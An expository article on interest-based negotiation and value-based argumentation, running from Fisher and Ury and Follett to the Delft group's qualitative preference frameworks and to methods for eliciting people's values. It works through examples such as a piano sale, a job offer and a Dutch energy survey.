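# Value-based argumentation and interest-based negotiation

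## What separates a position from an interest or a value?

Interest-based negotiation and value-based argumentation are two approaches to disagreement in which the parties exchange their reasons as well as their demands. Economists and computer scientists more often model negotiation as an exchange of offers. In these models, each party has a fixed ranking of the possible agreements, the list of items to settle is also fixed, and the parties exchange offers until both accept one or somebody walks away. Human negotiators usually explain themselves too, and how the other side can use an explanation depends on whether it concerns a need, an aim or a principle.

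### A sale with two issues

Suppose Ruth is selling a piano and Omar wants to buy it. Their agreement must settle two items, called *issues*: the price and the day of collection. Ruth asks for $800 and collection this Friday. Omar offers $700 and wants to collect at the end of the month. A party's *position* is what it demands or offers on the issues.

An *interest* is the need or concern that a position serves. Ruth's mother is moving in on Saturday and needs somewhere to sleep, which is why Ruth cares about Friday. Omar changes flats on the last day of the month and has nowhere to put a piano before then. A *goal* is more specific than an interest. It is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about, in Ruth's case a spare room with no piano in it by Saturday. Formal models usually represent interests as goals, because a program can check whether a state of affairs holds. A *value*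 is a general principle that an action can promote or demote. Care for one's family and thrift are both values, and Ruth ranks care for her family higher.

Without a deal, Ruth can sell to a dealer who will pay $650 and collect at the end of the month, and Omar can buy a similar piano from a shop for $850, with delivery on the same day. These alternatives set their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept. For a month-end collection, these are $650 for her and $850 for him. A deal is *individually rational* if it leaves neither of them worse off than no deal and at least one of them better off, so any month-end price from $650 to $850 qualifies. At $750, each gains $100. Raising the price to $760 would help Ruth by $10 and hurt Omar by $10, so a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, has to involve the date or something they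 have not yet discussed.

### The advice to look behind positions

Roger Fisher and William Ury, of the Harvard Negotiation Project, gave the best-known version of this advice in *Getting to Yes* (1981). One of its four rules is to focus on interests, not positions. In one of their examples, Israel and Egypt both insisted in 1978 on occupying the Sinai Peninsula. Israel wanted security and Egypt wanted sovereignty. The 1979 peace treaty served both interests by returning the land to Egypt and limiting the forces Egypt could keep there.

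Mary Parker Follett, an American social reformer who lectured to business managers, had set out the idea half a century earlier, in January 1925. *Constructive Conflict* (Follett, 1925) distinguished three ways of dealing with conflict: domination, in which one side wins; compromise, in which each side gives something up; and integration, in which the parties find a solution that has room for both desires. Her example came from a small room in a Harvard library, where another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting, because he only wanted more air and she only wanted to keep the north wind off herself.

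Follett objected to compromise partly because it obscures what each side wants. A party that expects to be bargained down asks for more than it hopes to get, so the other side learns very little from its demand. In one Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid women in the industry earned eight or nine dollars a week and their representatives asked for a minimum of $22.40, so the employers still didn't know what the women thought they should have. Follett advised managers to look for "the real demand as against the demand put forward". She did not think this would always dissolve the conflict, and Cohen (2020), in *A Labor Theory of Negotiation*, quotes her example of two sons who both want the old family home.

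Richard Walton and Robert McKersie turned the idea into a theory in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), a study of bargaining between unions and employers. *Negotiating Transformation* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton, 1989), which later summarized their scheme, describes *distributive bargaining* as the part of a negotiation that resolves pure conflicts of interest by dividing a fixed sum. The parties build up their power and try to convince each other of it. In *integrative bargaining*, they exchange accurate information and explore underlying interests to find those that are common or complementary and to solve problems they share. Most negotiations contain some of each, and a move that helps with one can harm the other.

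Cohen emphasizes a change between Follett's work and Walton and McKersie's 1965 book. Follett thought that people revise what they want as they confront each other's interests and act together, a process she called revaluation. She hoped that workers and managers would come to want common ends. In Walton and McKersie's model, the parties bring their preferences with them and look for an arrangement that satisfies both sets better. By 1986 the negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius were calling this process "creating value", where "value" meant what a person would pay for a thing. This is better called a *valuation*, to distinguish it from principles such as fairness. Cohen makes a political point about what the field lost when it stopped asking about the common good, but the contrast also separates two kinds of information that a negotiator might want from the other side.

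### How much a party cares, and why

Omar could learn how much Ruth cares about the date compared with the price (her priorities), or why she cares about the date at all (her reasons). Writers on negotiation often call both "interests", though knowing each would let Omar do different things.

Knowing the parties' priorities is enough for *logrolling*, the trading of concessions across issues to which the parties give different weight. Suppose a Friday collection is worth $150 more to Ruth than a month-end one and would cost Omar $60 in storage. He can concede the date in return for a lower price. At $660 with collection on Friday, Ruth gets $10 more than the dealer would pay her, plus the date she values at $150. Omar pays $190 less than the shop charges and spends $60 of the saving on storage. Both do better than they would by splitting the difference on price with a month-end collection.

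| Agreement | Price | Collection | Ruth's gain over no deal | Omar's gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference on price | $750 | Month-end | $100 | $100 |
| Trade the price for the date | $660 | Friday | $160 | $130 |
| Move the piano into Ruth's hallway | $700 | Month-end | $180 | $150 |

Walton and McKersie called this "utility matching," in which each side gets the issue that matters most to it and that the other can most easily concede. Price is the textbook example of a distributive issue, but in this trade one side concedes on price to get the date it wants. Indisputably's *Moving Negotiation Theory from the Tower of Babel* reports Sebenius's more general point that dividing money is not inherently distributive or integrative.

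Omar can propose the trade knowing only that Friday is worth more to Ruth than storage costs him. He doesn't need to know about her mother, but if he does, he can ask whether the piano has to leave the house or only the spare room. Ruth could keep it in her hallway for a few weeks, a nuisance she would put at $20, and Omar would then need no storage. At $700 both gain more than they did from the trade, as the last row of the table shows. This agreement settles where the piano stands in the meantime, an issue neither of them had listed, and they could not have found it just by learning how much weight each puts on price and date.

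Reasons can also change how someone ranks the possible deals. Perhaps Ruth wants the room cleared because she believes a bed won't fit beside the piano. Omar has measured the piano and shows her that the bed will fit, so a Friday collection is no longer worth an extra $150 to her. Before the conversation, she preferred $660 on Friday (a gain of $160) to $750 at the end of the month (a gain of $100). Afterwards, the Friday deal gains her only $10, so she prefers the later one.

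*Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) uses a similar case to introduce the subject to computer scientists. A buyer asks for a discount on a station wagon, and the seller refuses and suggests a sedan instead. The buyer explains that he has a big family, the seller tells him that modern sedans are roomy enough for one, and he agrees to look at sedans. In the paper's other example, two children fight over a banana. The dispute looks at first like a single indivisible issue but is really two, because one child wants to eat the banana and the other wants the peel, to make the teacher slip.

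The reason behind a position is sometimes of little use in a negotiation. Rahwan and colleagues also imagine a buyer who wants a green car because he likes green. Nobody can prove him wrong, as they could if he believed a red car was green, and he is entitled to reject every argument on grounds of taste. Asking him why he wants green therefore gives the seller almost nothing to work with.

Negotiators sometimes get from the reasons behind a position to new issues they can bargain over. In the 1980s Xerox announced that it would subcontract about 150 jobs, and the union replied that it could not keep cooperating with the company's employee involvement programme while its members lost work. The company's reason was cost, so the parties gave a team of hourly workers six months to look for savings. Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues report that the team found more than the $3 million needed to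 keep the work in house. The savings depended on changes to work rules and to the company's accounting principles, including some matters that management was not used to discussing with the union. The two sides then agreed the changes in collective bargaining. The authors chose a small number of cases to illustrate their ideas, so this one does not show how often such a search succeeds.

None of this settles the price. With the piano in the hallway, any price from $520 to $850 leaves neither Ruth nor Omar worse off than no deal. That range is wider than the one they started with, so they have more to fight over. In 1984 James J. White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, criticized *Getting to Yes* mainly for neglecting this problem. He argued that Fisher and Ury relied on anecdote and said too little about the part of negotiation in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Fisher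 answered that the book was meant as advice, and that the parties can treat how to divide the gains as a shared problem. Ruth and Omar might, for instance, look up what pianos of that age usually sell for, which works if such a figure exists and both accept it as the standard. A year later, replying to another critic, Fisher conceded that the book "probably overstates the case against positional bargaining".

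Chris Provis raised a different difficulty in 1996: positions and interests can overlap. A party may have an interest in holding its own side together, and it may adopt a position because that position does so. A union leader whose members have united around a demand cannot easily swap it for something else that serves the same interest. The distinction between positions and interests is still worth drawing despite this overlap.

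### Why a value is more than a large goal

Ruth's goal is to clear the room by Saturday, and once she has done that she can forget about it. Her care for her family has no end point. It will affect whether she takes a job in another city and whether she lends her brother the car, and it helps her rank competing goals, such as housing her mother and getting the best price for the piano.

Goals also form hierarchies. In Rahwan and colleagues' scheme, a traveller wants a ticket to get to Sydney, and wants to get to Sydney for a conference. If the organisers cancel the conference, the traveller no longer has that reason to buy the ticket. A car buyer wants airbags to be safe. Safety is a borderline case between a goal and a value, and a rough test is whether the person could ever achieve it and be done. Getting home safely tonight is a goal, but safety is a value when the person also uses it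 to choose which flat to rent and which sports the children may play.

The difference affects what disclosure can do. A goal usually points to other ways of reaching it, as the empty room pointed to the hallway. A value may explain many choices without suggesting a substitute for the demand. Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues describe a paper mill where International Paper wanted to phase out extra pay for Sunday work over several years. The company thought the request modest, but the union treated it as a matter of principle because Sunday was a special day for families, and the talks deteriorated in ways that neither side had expected. If the union had cared only about income, a higher weekday rate might have met the concern, but it is harder to say what the company could have offered in place of Sundays.

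### Where preferences come from

Two lines of research make these distinctions precise enough for a computer to use. *Value-based argumentation* labels each argument with the value it promotes and uses a ranking of values to decide between conflicting arguments. Research on *interest-based negotiation*, as computer scientists use the term, began with the 2003 paper by Rahwan and colleagues. The paper starts from the premise that an agent (a person, or a program acting for one) adopts its preferences in order to pursue goals. Another agent that learns those goals can question them or propose different ways to achieve them. This makes interest-based negotiation a branch of *argumentation-based negotiation*, in which agents exchange reasons as well as offers. *Motivational information* is what a party discloses about its interests, goals or values, as opposed to its offers.

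Researchers in both fields ask where preferences come from. In standard bargaining models, each party's ranking of the outcomes is given. Researchers on value-based argumentation trace a choice to the principles a person ranks highest, while those on interest-based negotiation trace it to the person's goals and beliefs about what would achieve them. Under either approach, a negotiator who knows that Ruth wants an empty room and puts family above thrift still needs a rule for working out how she would rank the agreements she might sign.

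## How can a ranking of outcomes be derived from interests?

A negotiator needs to know how all the acceptable agreements compare, because the other side will seldom accept the one that is best for her. Ranking them all by hand quickly becomes impractical, since ten issues with two options each allow 1,024 agreements. In *Interest-Based Preference Reasoning*, Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) proposed comparing outcomes (possible agreements) by the interests they satisfy instead of the issues they settle. They worked at Delft University of Technology on the Pocket Negotiator, a project to build a program that advises people negotiating over jobs and houses.

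### A wish for a car that depends on the office

Suppose Lena has a job offer with two issues still open. She could work in an office by the station or in a remote one on a business park, and she could have a company car or not. She wants the car if she works at the remote office, but would rather do without it if she works by the station. Her preference about the car is *conditional*, meaning it depends on how another issue turns out.

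Designers of negotiation software commonly represent preferences with a weighted sum. The program scores each option on each issue, multiplies the score by a weight for the importance of the issue, and adds the results:

U(outcome) = w_office × u(office) + w_car × u(car)

No choice of weights and scores fits Lena's preferences, because in this formula the car changes the total by the same amount wherever she works. If that amount is positive, she should want the car at both offices, and if it is negative, at neither.

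Lena's reasons are simpler than her preferences. She wants a short commute, which either the station office or a car would give her. She also wants extra cash pay, which the employer offers to anyone who does without a car.

| Outcome | Short commute | Extra cash |
|---|---|---|
| Station, no car | Yes | Yes |
| Station, car | Yes | No |
| Remote, car | Yes | No |
| Remote, no car | No | Yes |

Lena cares more about a short commute than about the cash. The station office without a car is best because it gives her both. The two outcomes with a car tie, and the remote office without a car comes last. At the station office, she would lose the cash by taking a car and gain nothing. At the remote office, a car would give her the short commute, for which she is willing to give up the cash. Her wish for a car, which is conditional on the office, therefore follows from two unconditional interests.

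Another way to handle such cases is to keep the issues and write down the conditions in a *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, which has a table for each issue listing what the person prefers under each condition. In the standard example, a man prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers. If the two match, he wants a red shirt, because a white one would look dull. If they differ, he wants a white shirt, because a red one would look flashy. Visser and colleagues replace the conditions on the shirt with the interest behind them, a good combination of colours. The CP-net implicitly treats the jacket and trousers as more important than the shirt, because the preferred shirt colour depends on them. With interests as criteria, the man can rank a good combination above a black jacket.

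Interests also make it easier to add options. *Qualitative multi-criteria preference representation and reasoning* (Visser, 2012) describes a woman who would take Juan on holiday to Barcelona but Mario to Rome, because she wants to travel with someone who speaks the language. To add Seville as a destination and Carmen as another friend, one only has to tell the program that Seville is in Spain and Carmen speaks Spanish. With conditional preferences, the woman would have to rank all her friends again for each new destination.

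### With and without a ranking of the interests

The general rule in the 2011 paper sorts interests into levels of importance, with equally important interests on the same level. Given two outcomes, a person prefers the one that satisfies more interests on the most important level where the numbers differ. She is indifferent if both satisfy the same number on every level.

This rule covers two older ways of combining criteria. If nobody has compared the interests with each other, it gives a *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") order, in which outcome *a* beats *b* only if it satisfies every interest that *b* satisfies and at least one more. If the person has ranked all her interests, possibly with ties, it gives a *lexicographic* order. She compares two outcomes on the most important level and looks at the next level only if they tie, as in alphabetical ordering.

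Suppose Lena hasn't yet said which of her interests matters more. The station office without a car still comes first, and the two outcomes with a car still tie. But the remote office without a car gives her cash but no short commute, while the outcomes with a car give her a short commute but no cash. Neither satisfies everything the other does, so they are incomparable in the ceteris paribus order. This is different from a tie. If Lena had called the interests equally important, she would be indifferent between these three outcomes, because each would satisfy one interest on the same level.

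| What Lena says about her interests | Order of the outcomes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Station without car is best; the two car outcomes tie; remote without car is not comparable with them |
| Commute matters more | Station without car; the two car outcomes; remote without car |
| Cash matters more | Station without car; remote without car; the two car outcomes |
| Both matter equally | Station without car; the other three tie |

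If one outcome is preferred to another under the ceteris paribus order, it is also preferred under the lexicographic order, however the person ranks her interests. The lexicographic order also compares the pairs that the ceteris paribus order leaves open, and for those pairs the result depends on the ranking. If Lena put cash first, she would refuse the car at both offices, so her preference would no longer be conditional. An employer who knows her two interests but not their ranking can tell that she would like the station office without a car best, but not whether to offer her a car if the only free desk is at the remote office.

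### Arguments for and against the car

Visser and colleagues turned this definition into rules for building arguments, partly so that a program could explain its advice. The program starts from facts about the outcomes, a list of the person's interests with whatever ranking she has given, and rules that link issues to interests, such as "a car gives a short commute". Four kinds of inference do most of the work:

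1. From a fact and a linking rule, conclude that an outcome satisfies an interest.
2. Count the interests that an outcome satisfies on one level of importance.
3. If *a* has a higher count than *b* on some level, conclude that the person prefers *a*.
4. If the counts differ on a more important level, conclude that step 3 does not apply to the less important one.

In Lena's choice at the remote office, one argument starts from the fact that a car would give her a short commute. She satisfies one interest on that level with the car and none without it, so she prefers to have the car. An opposing argument starts from the cash, where she satisfies one interest without the car and none with it, so she prefers to do without the car. Two arguments with contradictory conclusions *rebut* each other, and each defeats the other. If Lena has not ranked her interests, the program can defend either conclusion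 but has no basis for choosing one.

Once Lena says that the commute matters more, the program can use the fourth rule to build a third argument. The outcomes differ on a more important level than cash, so the cash alone doesn't justify inferring a preference. This argument *undercuts* the argument for the cash, meaning that it attacks the inference, not the conclusion. Only a more important level can undercut an argument, and no level is above the commute, so the argument for the car stands. The program therefore concludes that Lena wants the car.

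If an outcome satisfies three equally important interests, someone could build an argument that counts only two of them and reach the wrong preference. To prevent this, another rule undercuts any count that leaves out a satisfied interest.

Visser and colleagues proved that the accepted arguments yield exactly the ceteris paribus order when the interests are unranked, and exactly the lexicographic order when they are completely ranked. The proof assumes that the program has the right list of interests and correctly works out which outcomes satisfy them. Using arguments lets the user see where the ranking came from and allows rules to have exceptions, but the ranking is no better than one computed directly from the definition.

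For example, the program could assume that a car gives Lena a short commute unless someone shows that the road to the business park is congested. If she learns that the drive takes an hour every morning, the argument for the car fails. The remote office with a car then satisfies neither of her interests, and she would rather have the cash. Her interests and their ranking stay the same, as Ruth's did when Omar showed her that a bed would fit beside the piano.

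### Missing and doubtful facts

Some facts about an offer may be unknown, for example if the employer has not yet decided where Lena will work. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2012), in *Argumentation-Based Qualitative Preference Modelling with Incomplete and Uncertain Information*, handle such gaps by considering the best and worst ways to fill them in, which they call the most and least preferred completions. If the least preferred completion of one offer is still better than the most preferred completion of another, the missing facts cannot reverse the preference.

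If the employer promises Lena a car, the location of the office makes no difference to her. She gets a short commute and no cash at either location, so she can rank the offer straight away. If the employer rules out a car, the offer could be either her favourite or her least preferred outcome, depending on the location. Any offer with a car falls between those two, so she cannot compare it with the offer without a car until she knows where the office is. She can therefore use her interests to work out which missing facts are worth asking about.

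She may also have a belief she isn't sure of, such as a colleague's guess that the office will be by the station. Visser and colleagues sort beliefs into levels of certainty and discuss several strategies for using these levels alongside levels of importance. Some strategies are purely qualitative, and two others, which they call compensatory, draw on the idea of subjective probability.

A program can also fill gaps in its information by assuming what is normally true. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker, in *An Argumentation Framework for Qualitative Multi-Criteria Preferences*, add background knowledge from which the program derives missing facts by default. If the firm usually puts new staff by the station, the program could assume that Lena will work there until it gets information to the contrary. It can then rank more offers than it could by comparing best and worst completions, but it may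 have to change its advice later.

### Interests that come in degrees

In the 2011 framework, an outcome either satisfies an interest or does not, so an extra $10 a month and an extra $1,000 count the same. The Delft group's next framework, *Qualitative Preference Systems*, removes this restriction. Each system contains variables, their possible values, constraints on how the values combine, the outcomes that meet those constraints, and criteria for comparing the outcomes. The constraints can also define interests in terms of issues. In Lena's case, "short commute" is true if the office is by the station or she has a car.

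The criteria are of three kinds. A *simple criterion* orders the values of one variable, for example more cash above less. A *cardinality criterion* counts how many of several equally important sub-criteria favour each outcome. A *lexicographic criterion* gives some sub-criteria priority over others. Writing *a* ⪰ *b* for "*a* is at least as good as *b*" and *a* ≻ *b* for "*a* is better than *b*", its definition is:

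Outcome *a* ranks at least as high as outcome *b* (*a* ⪰ *b*) if, for every sub-criterion *s*, *a* is at least as good as *b* on *s*, or *a* is strictly better than *b* (*a* ≻ *b*) on some sub-criterion with priority over *s*.

Criteria can contain other criteria, so a person can arrange them in a tree. A holidaymaker might rank climates by sunshine first and temperature second, then use "good weather" as one of several criteria for choosing a destination.

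Counting how many criteria favor one outcome over another can produce circular preferences when the criteria have more than two levels. Suppose three equally important criteria rank three job offers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Visser avoids this by allowing a cardinality criterion to count only yes-or-no goals. The criterion then ranks outcomes by the total number of goals they satisfy, so the ranking cannot be circular.

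She then shows how to express degrees as a series of such goals. For a hotel, the goals might be a price that is at most expensive, at most average and at most cheap, and a rating of at least two, three and four stars. A cheap two-star hotel, an average-priced three-star hotel and an expensive four-star hotel each satisfy four of the six goals, so they tie, and one extra star makes up for one step up in price. The person still has to choose the steps, and a different choice could produce a different ranking.

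### Starting from values

Lena and her employer will probably agree about whether a car shortens her commute, but people agree much less about what serves a value such as fairness or comfort. Earlier systems that used values to justify actions assumed a list of which values each action promotes. Because values are abstract and open to interpretation, Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2009), in *Practical reasoning using values. Giving meaning to values*, define them as preferences and give *argument schemes*, or standard patterns of reasoning, for arguing about whether something promotes a value.

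*Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, a follow-up by van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, sets out the method in more detail. It represents a value as a *perspective*, an ordering of outcomes in one respect, such as how much fun they are. A person's overall preference is also a perspective. If one perspective positively influences another, an outcome that is better from the first is probably better from the second. If the influence is negative, the outcome is probably worse from the second. For example, cost counts against a house in a buyer's overall preference, so there is a reason to think the buyer prefers a $150,000 house to a $200,000 one, though other reasons may defeat this one.

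Two of the house buyers in the paper care about fun, but one thinks a central neighbourhood is fun and the other wants to be close to nature. They would rank the same houses differently even though they share the value. They can argue about the link between fun and the neighbourhood, for example by pointing out that the centre is noisy. Lena might similarly defend the short commute as a way to care for her family. Her partner, who cares about the family just as much, could reply that the extra cash would pay for childcare.

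The two research groups disagree about how to combine several values. Van der Weide and colleagues' 2009 account assumes an order on sets of values. Visser and colleagues object to this and want to derive that order from a ranking of single values. Five values can form 32 sets, so a person would have much less to specify if she only had to rank the five. However, Visser and colleagues' 2011 framework takes the interests and their ranking as given, while van der Weide and colleagues' schemes would let Lena and her partner argue about why the commute matters.

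### What a ranking saves and what it loses

A weighted sum can reproduce Lena's preferences if it weights her interests instead of the office and the car. Any positive weights work as long as the commute has the larger one. Her conditional wish for a car is therefore a reason to use interests as criteria, which can still be given numerical weights.

The Delft group argues against using numbers because people find them hard to supply. Visser and colleagues note that we say we like one thing more than another, but that it seems strange to say we like it exactly twice as much. The only judgment Lena has to make about importance is which of her two interests comes first. But she also has to explain which options serve which interests, which a weighted sum over the issues would not require. Visser and colleagues did not measure whether the total effort is smaller. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2012)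 later proposed that the program ask a user to explain a preference and then revise its model until it would give the same explanation, which might spread the effort out.

There is some evidence that people choose in roughly this way. Visser and colleagues cite experiments in which Bonnefon and Fargier compared several qualitative rules for weighing positive and negative aspects. Rules that count aspects, as the lexicographic order does, best predicted people's choices. The experiments compared only qualitative rules, so they do not show whether a weighted sum would have predicted the choices better.

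A lexicographic ranking does not allow *compensation*, where several lesser advantages together outweigh a greater one. Visser and colleagues illustrate this with Paul, who is looking for a house. He cares most, and equally, about size, a garden and being close to work. He cares less about nearby shops and quiet, and least about whether the house is detached.

| House | Size, garden, close to work | Shops, quiet | Detached | Total |
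|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | No | 3 |
| Villa | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Cottage | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | Yes | 4 |

The apartment ranks first and the cottage last, although the cottage has the most attributes. A weighted sum gives the same ranking if each attribute is worth 10, 2 or 1 points, depending on its level. With 5, 4 and 3 points instead, the cottage comes first with 16, ahead of the apartment with 14 and the villa with 13. Paul may well prefer the cottage, but a lexicographic order over these levels cannot represent that preference.

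The ranking also leaves out how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, which matters a good deal in bargaining. In the piano sale, Ruth could trade price for an earlier collection because Friday was worth $150 more to her than the end of the month. If she had said only that the date took priority over the price, a program taking her literally would have advised her to accept $1 on Friday over $1,000 at the end of the month. Lena's employer faces the same difficulty in trying to find out how much cash would make up for a long commute, because Lena's ranking implies that no amount would.

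### Does it lead to more creative deals?

Visser and colleagues wrote in 2011 that modelling interests "can lead to better, more creative deals in negotiation". For example, suppose the station office is full and the employer would rather not pay for a car. Someone who knows that Lena wants the car only for the commute could suggest a free shuttle bus to the business park. Once the program has the rule that a shuttle gives a short commute, it will rank the remote office with a shuttle and no car as equal to her favourite outcome, without needing more information about her preferences. But somebody has to think of the shuttle first, because the program ranks only the outcomes that its variables can describe.

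The Delft group had not tested the claim. The 2011 paper supported it with earlier writing on negotiation and a story about two sisters and an orange, much like the one about the children and the banana. Visser's thesis, finished in December 2012, still listed building the system, trying it on users and simulating negotiations as future work. The studies she knew of on how well interest-based negotiation works covered only problems in which agents redistribute tasks among themselves, not negotiations like Lena's, where the possible agreements satisfy people to different degrees.

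## How can a person's interests and values be found out?

The ranking methods from Delft need a list of a person's interests as input. Lena could say what she wants and why. A program could also infer her interests from a questionnaire, her past choices, reasons she has written down or a conversation with her. All of these sources can mislead, in different ways.

### Asking people directly

Market researchers often use an interview technique called *laddering*, in which the interviewer keeps asking why the last answer matters. For example, Lena wants a car (her position) because it would shorten her commute (an interest). A shorter commute matters because she wants to be home before her children go to bed (a goal), and that matters because she puts her family first (a value).

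The weakness of laddering is that the interviewer assumes there is a reason each time they ask "why". Someone who wants a car out of habit will probably still come up with a reason, and almost any demand can lead to family, health or happiness if the interviewer asks "why" enough times.

Questionnaires put the same questions to everyone. The best known come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who argued that people in all cultures recognise the same basic values but rank them differently. His current list has 19, including achievement, tradition and care for nature. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, gave 20 people his 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each value. Each item describes a person, such as one who finds it important to care for nature, and respondents rate how like them that person is, from 1 to 6. Because some people give high ratings to everything,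 the researchers subtract a respondent's average rating from each value score. A 5 for tradition then counts for more from someone who averages 3 than from someone who averages 5.

Some participants later explained what had gone wrong with their answers. One had misread several questions. Another thought that Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of the scale, and a third had trouble with items where his answer depended on the situation. Even an accurate score would only describe what Lena values in her life in general, and her employer could not learn from it how the car relates to those values.

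*An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator* describes a tool that asks users about one particular negotiation and lets them describe their preferences without numbers. The Harvard advice about underlying concerns inspired the tool. Almost all bidding strategies need numbers, so the program then converts the user's profile, and one for the other party, into weighted sums. The conversion may lose conditional wishes, such as Lena's wish for a car.

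*Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes*, by Aydoğan and Jonker, reports that the program helped people reach better outcomes and reduced the effects of mental fatigue. Skilled negotiators did best but still benefited. Participants made better use of advice that appeared unprompted than of advice they had to click for, and they did not use the tools as well as they could have. The study tested help with bidding, so it does not show whether asking about interests contributed to the gains.

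### What a choice leaves open

A researcher can look at what people choose instead of asking them. For example, the researcher could observe whether a household chooses to install solar panels, buy a share in a distant wind farm or switch to a cheaper gas contract.

| Option | Sustainable | Saves money |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Yes | Yes |
| Wind farm share | Yes | No |
| Cheaper gas contract | No | Yes |

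A household that puts sustainability first ranks the panels first, the wind farm second and the gas contract last. A household that puts money first also ranks the panels first, but prefers the gas contract to the wind farm. Both install panels, so the choice does not reveal which value comes first. The difference only matters if the roof turns out to be too shaded and somebody has to propose an alternative.

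Watching more choices helps if people with different values would choose differently, but people also make mistakes. A household that takes the gas contract may care most about money, or it may care most about sustainability and have misread the brochure. Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it. An observer also needs assumptions or other evidence, such as the reasons people give.

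### An energy survey in Friesland

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, combined people's choices with their written reasons. Their data came from a survey held in April and May 2020 to help the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân plan its energy policy. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policy options and could write a reason for each option they gave points to. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 reasons. Four annotators marked the values they found in the reasons and agreed on a list of 18. Liscio and colleagues used five common ones: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking charge), cooperation and self-determination.

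To infer values from points, they needed to know which values each option serves. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 reasons across the whole survey cited it for that option. By this test, all five values are relevant to the two most popular options, letting the municipality take the lead and letting residents do it themselves. Points for either option raise all five values equally, so they can't be used to rank the values. Only cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant to a third option, large-scale generation at a few sites.

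Suppose Jelle gives 70 points to the municipality and 30 to large-scale generation. He explains only the first choice, writing that somebody has to take charge. The paper compares five ways of estimating his ranking:

1. **Choices only.** Add up the points of all the options to which a value is relevant. Cost-effectiveness and nature get 100 each, and the other three values get 70.
2. **Reasons only.** Count how often Jelle mentions each value. Leadership gets one mention and the others none.
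3. **Reasons as tie-breakers.** Start from the choices, and where two values tie, put one he mentions above one he does not.
4. **Reasons over choices.** If a value he mentions ranks below one he does not, assume that the unmentioned value played no part in his support for that option, and recount. Cost-effectiveness and nature lose the municipality's 70 points and drop to 30.
5. **Reasons compared across options.** This needs two reasons. If Jelle had backed the municipality for leadership and the residents for self-determination, each reason would suggest a different order. The program would stop counting the municipality's points towards self-determination and the residents' points towards leadership.

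Liscio and colleagues also combined the last three, applying the fifth method first, then the fourth, then the third.

| Method | Jelle's ranking, with ties in brackets |
|---|---|
| Choices only | (cost, nature), (leadership, cooperation, self-determination) |
| Reasons only | leadership, (all others) |
| Reasons as tie-breakers | (cost, nature), leadership, (cooperation, self-determination) |
| Reasons over choices | (leadership, cooperation, self-determination), (cost, nature) |
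| Combination | leadership, (cooperation, self-determination), (cost, nature) |

The combination puts leadership first, as Jelle's explanation suggests. It also puts cooperation above cost, though he mentioned neither, because the fourth method takes points only from values that ranked above leadership. The methods also cannot add links between values and options, only remove them. If Jelle had supported large-scale generation for the sake of leadership, which few others did, his 30 points would still not count towards leadership.

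### When the choice and the reason conflict

Liscio and colleagues give priority to the reason Jelle gave because they follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding. If Jelle cared about cost and thought his choice through, cost should have appeared in his explanation.

A conflict can also arise because the language model that labels the reasons misread Jelle's, in which case he should correct the label. If the label is right, he can reconsider his points or add a reason. Perhaps he thought it too obvious to mention that the plan should not waste money.

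To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They made 1,047 judgments and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. On the 269 comparisons that both could judge, they agreed 122 times, or 45%. For those 122, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Reasons alone did nearly as well as the combination, and the fifth method alone did slightly worse than choices. The choices-only method was at a disadvantage in this survey because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it came first, or tied for first, for everybody.

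The evaluators had also read the reasons, which favours methods that use them. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. The result therefore shows that a program can come closer to a human evaluator's interpretation by using reasons, though the two evaluators disagreed with each other more often than they agreed.

### Whom to ask again

A municipality cannot question hundreds of people a second time. Liscio and colleagues proposed starting with those whose choices and reasons point to the most different rankings. They measured the difference by the *Kemeny distance*:

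d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼₖ(choices) − xⱼₖ(reasons)|

Here xⱼₖ is 1 if value *j* ranks above value *k*, −1 if it ranks below and 0 if they tie. Each pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings put them in opposite orders, and 1 if they tie in only one ranking. With five values, the maximum distance is 20. Jelle's distance is 10 because his reasons reverse two pairs, which adds 4, and six other pairs tie in only one ranking, which adds 6.

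The researchers simulated the follow-up questions. They selected 39 participants at a time, used the annotators' labels as their answers and retrained a Dutch language model on those labels. Choosing people by Kemeny distance worked no better than choosing them at random or choosing the reasons the model was least sure how to label. With all three strategies, the model came close to its best performance after training on about 30% of the reasons. Choosing by distance may have done no better partly because it tends to pick people who write little, which gives the model less text to learn from. As Jelle's score illustrates, such people have many ties in their reasons-only ranking and therefore a large distance.

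### Reasons that mislead

People may not know why they chose something. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers most often picked the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments usually come from intuition, with the reasoning added afterwards. Liscio and colleagues mention Haidt's view in a footnote but set it aside because they want to support public deliberation, not model how individuals decide. That is reasonable for a municipality that has to justify a policy, but riskier for an employer trying to predict which offer Lena will accept.

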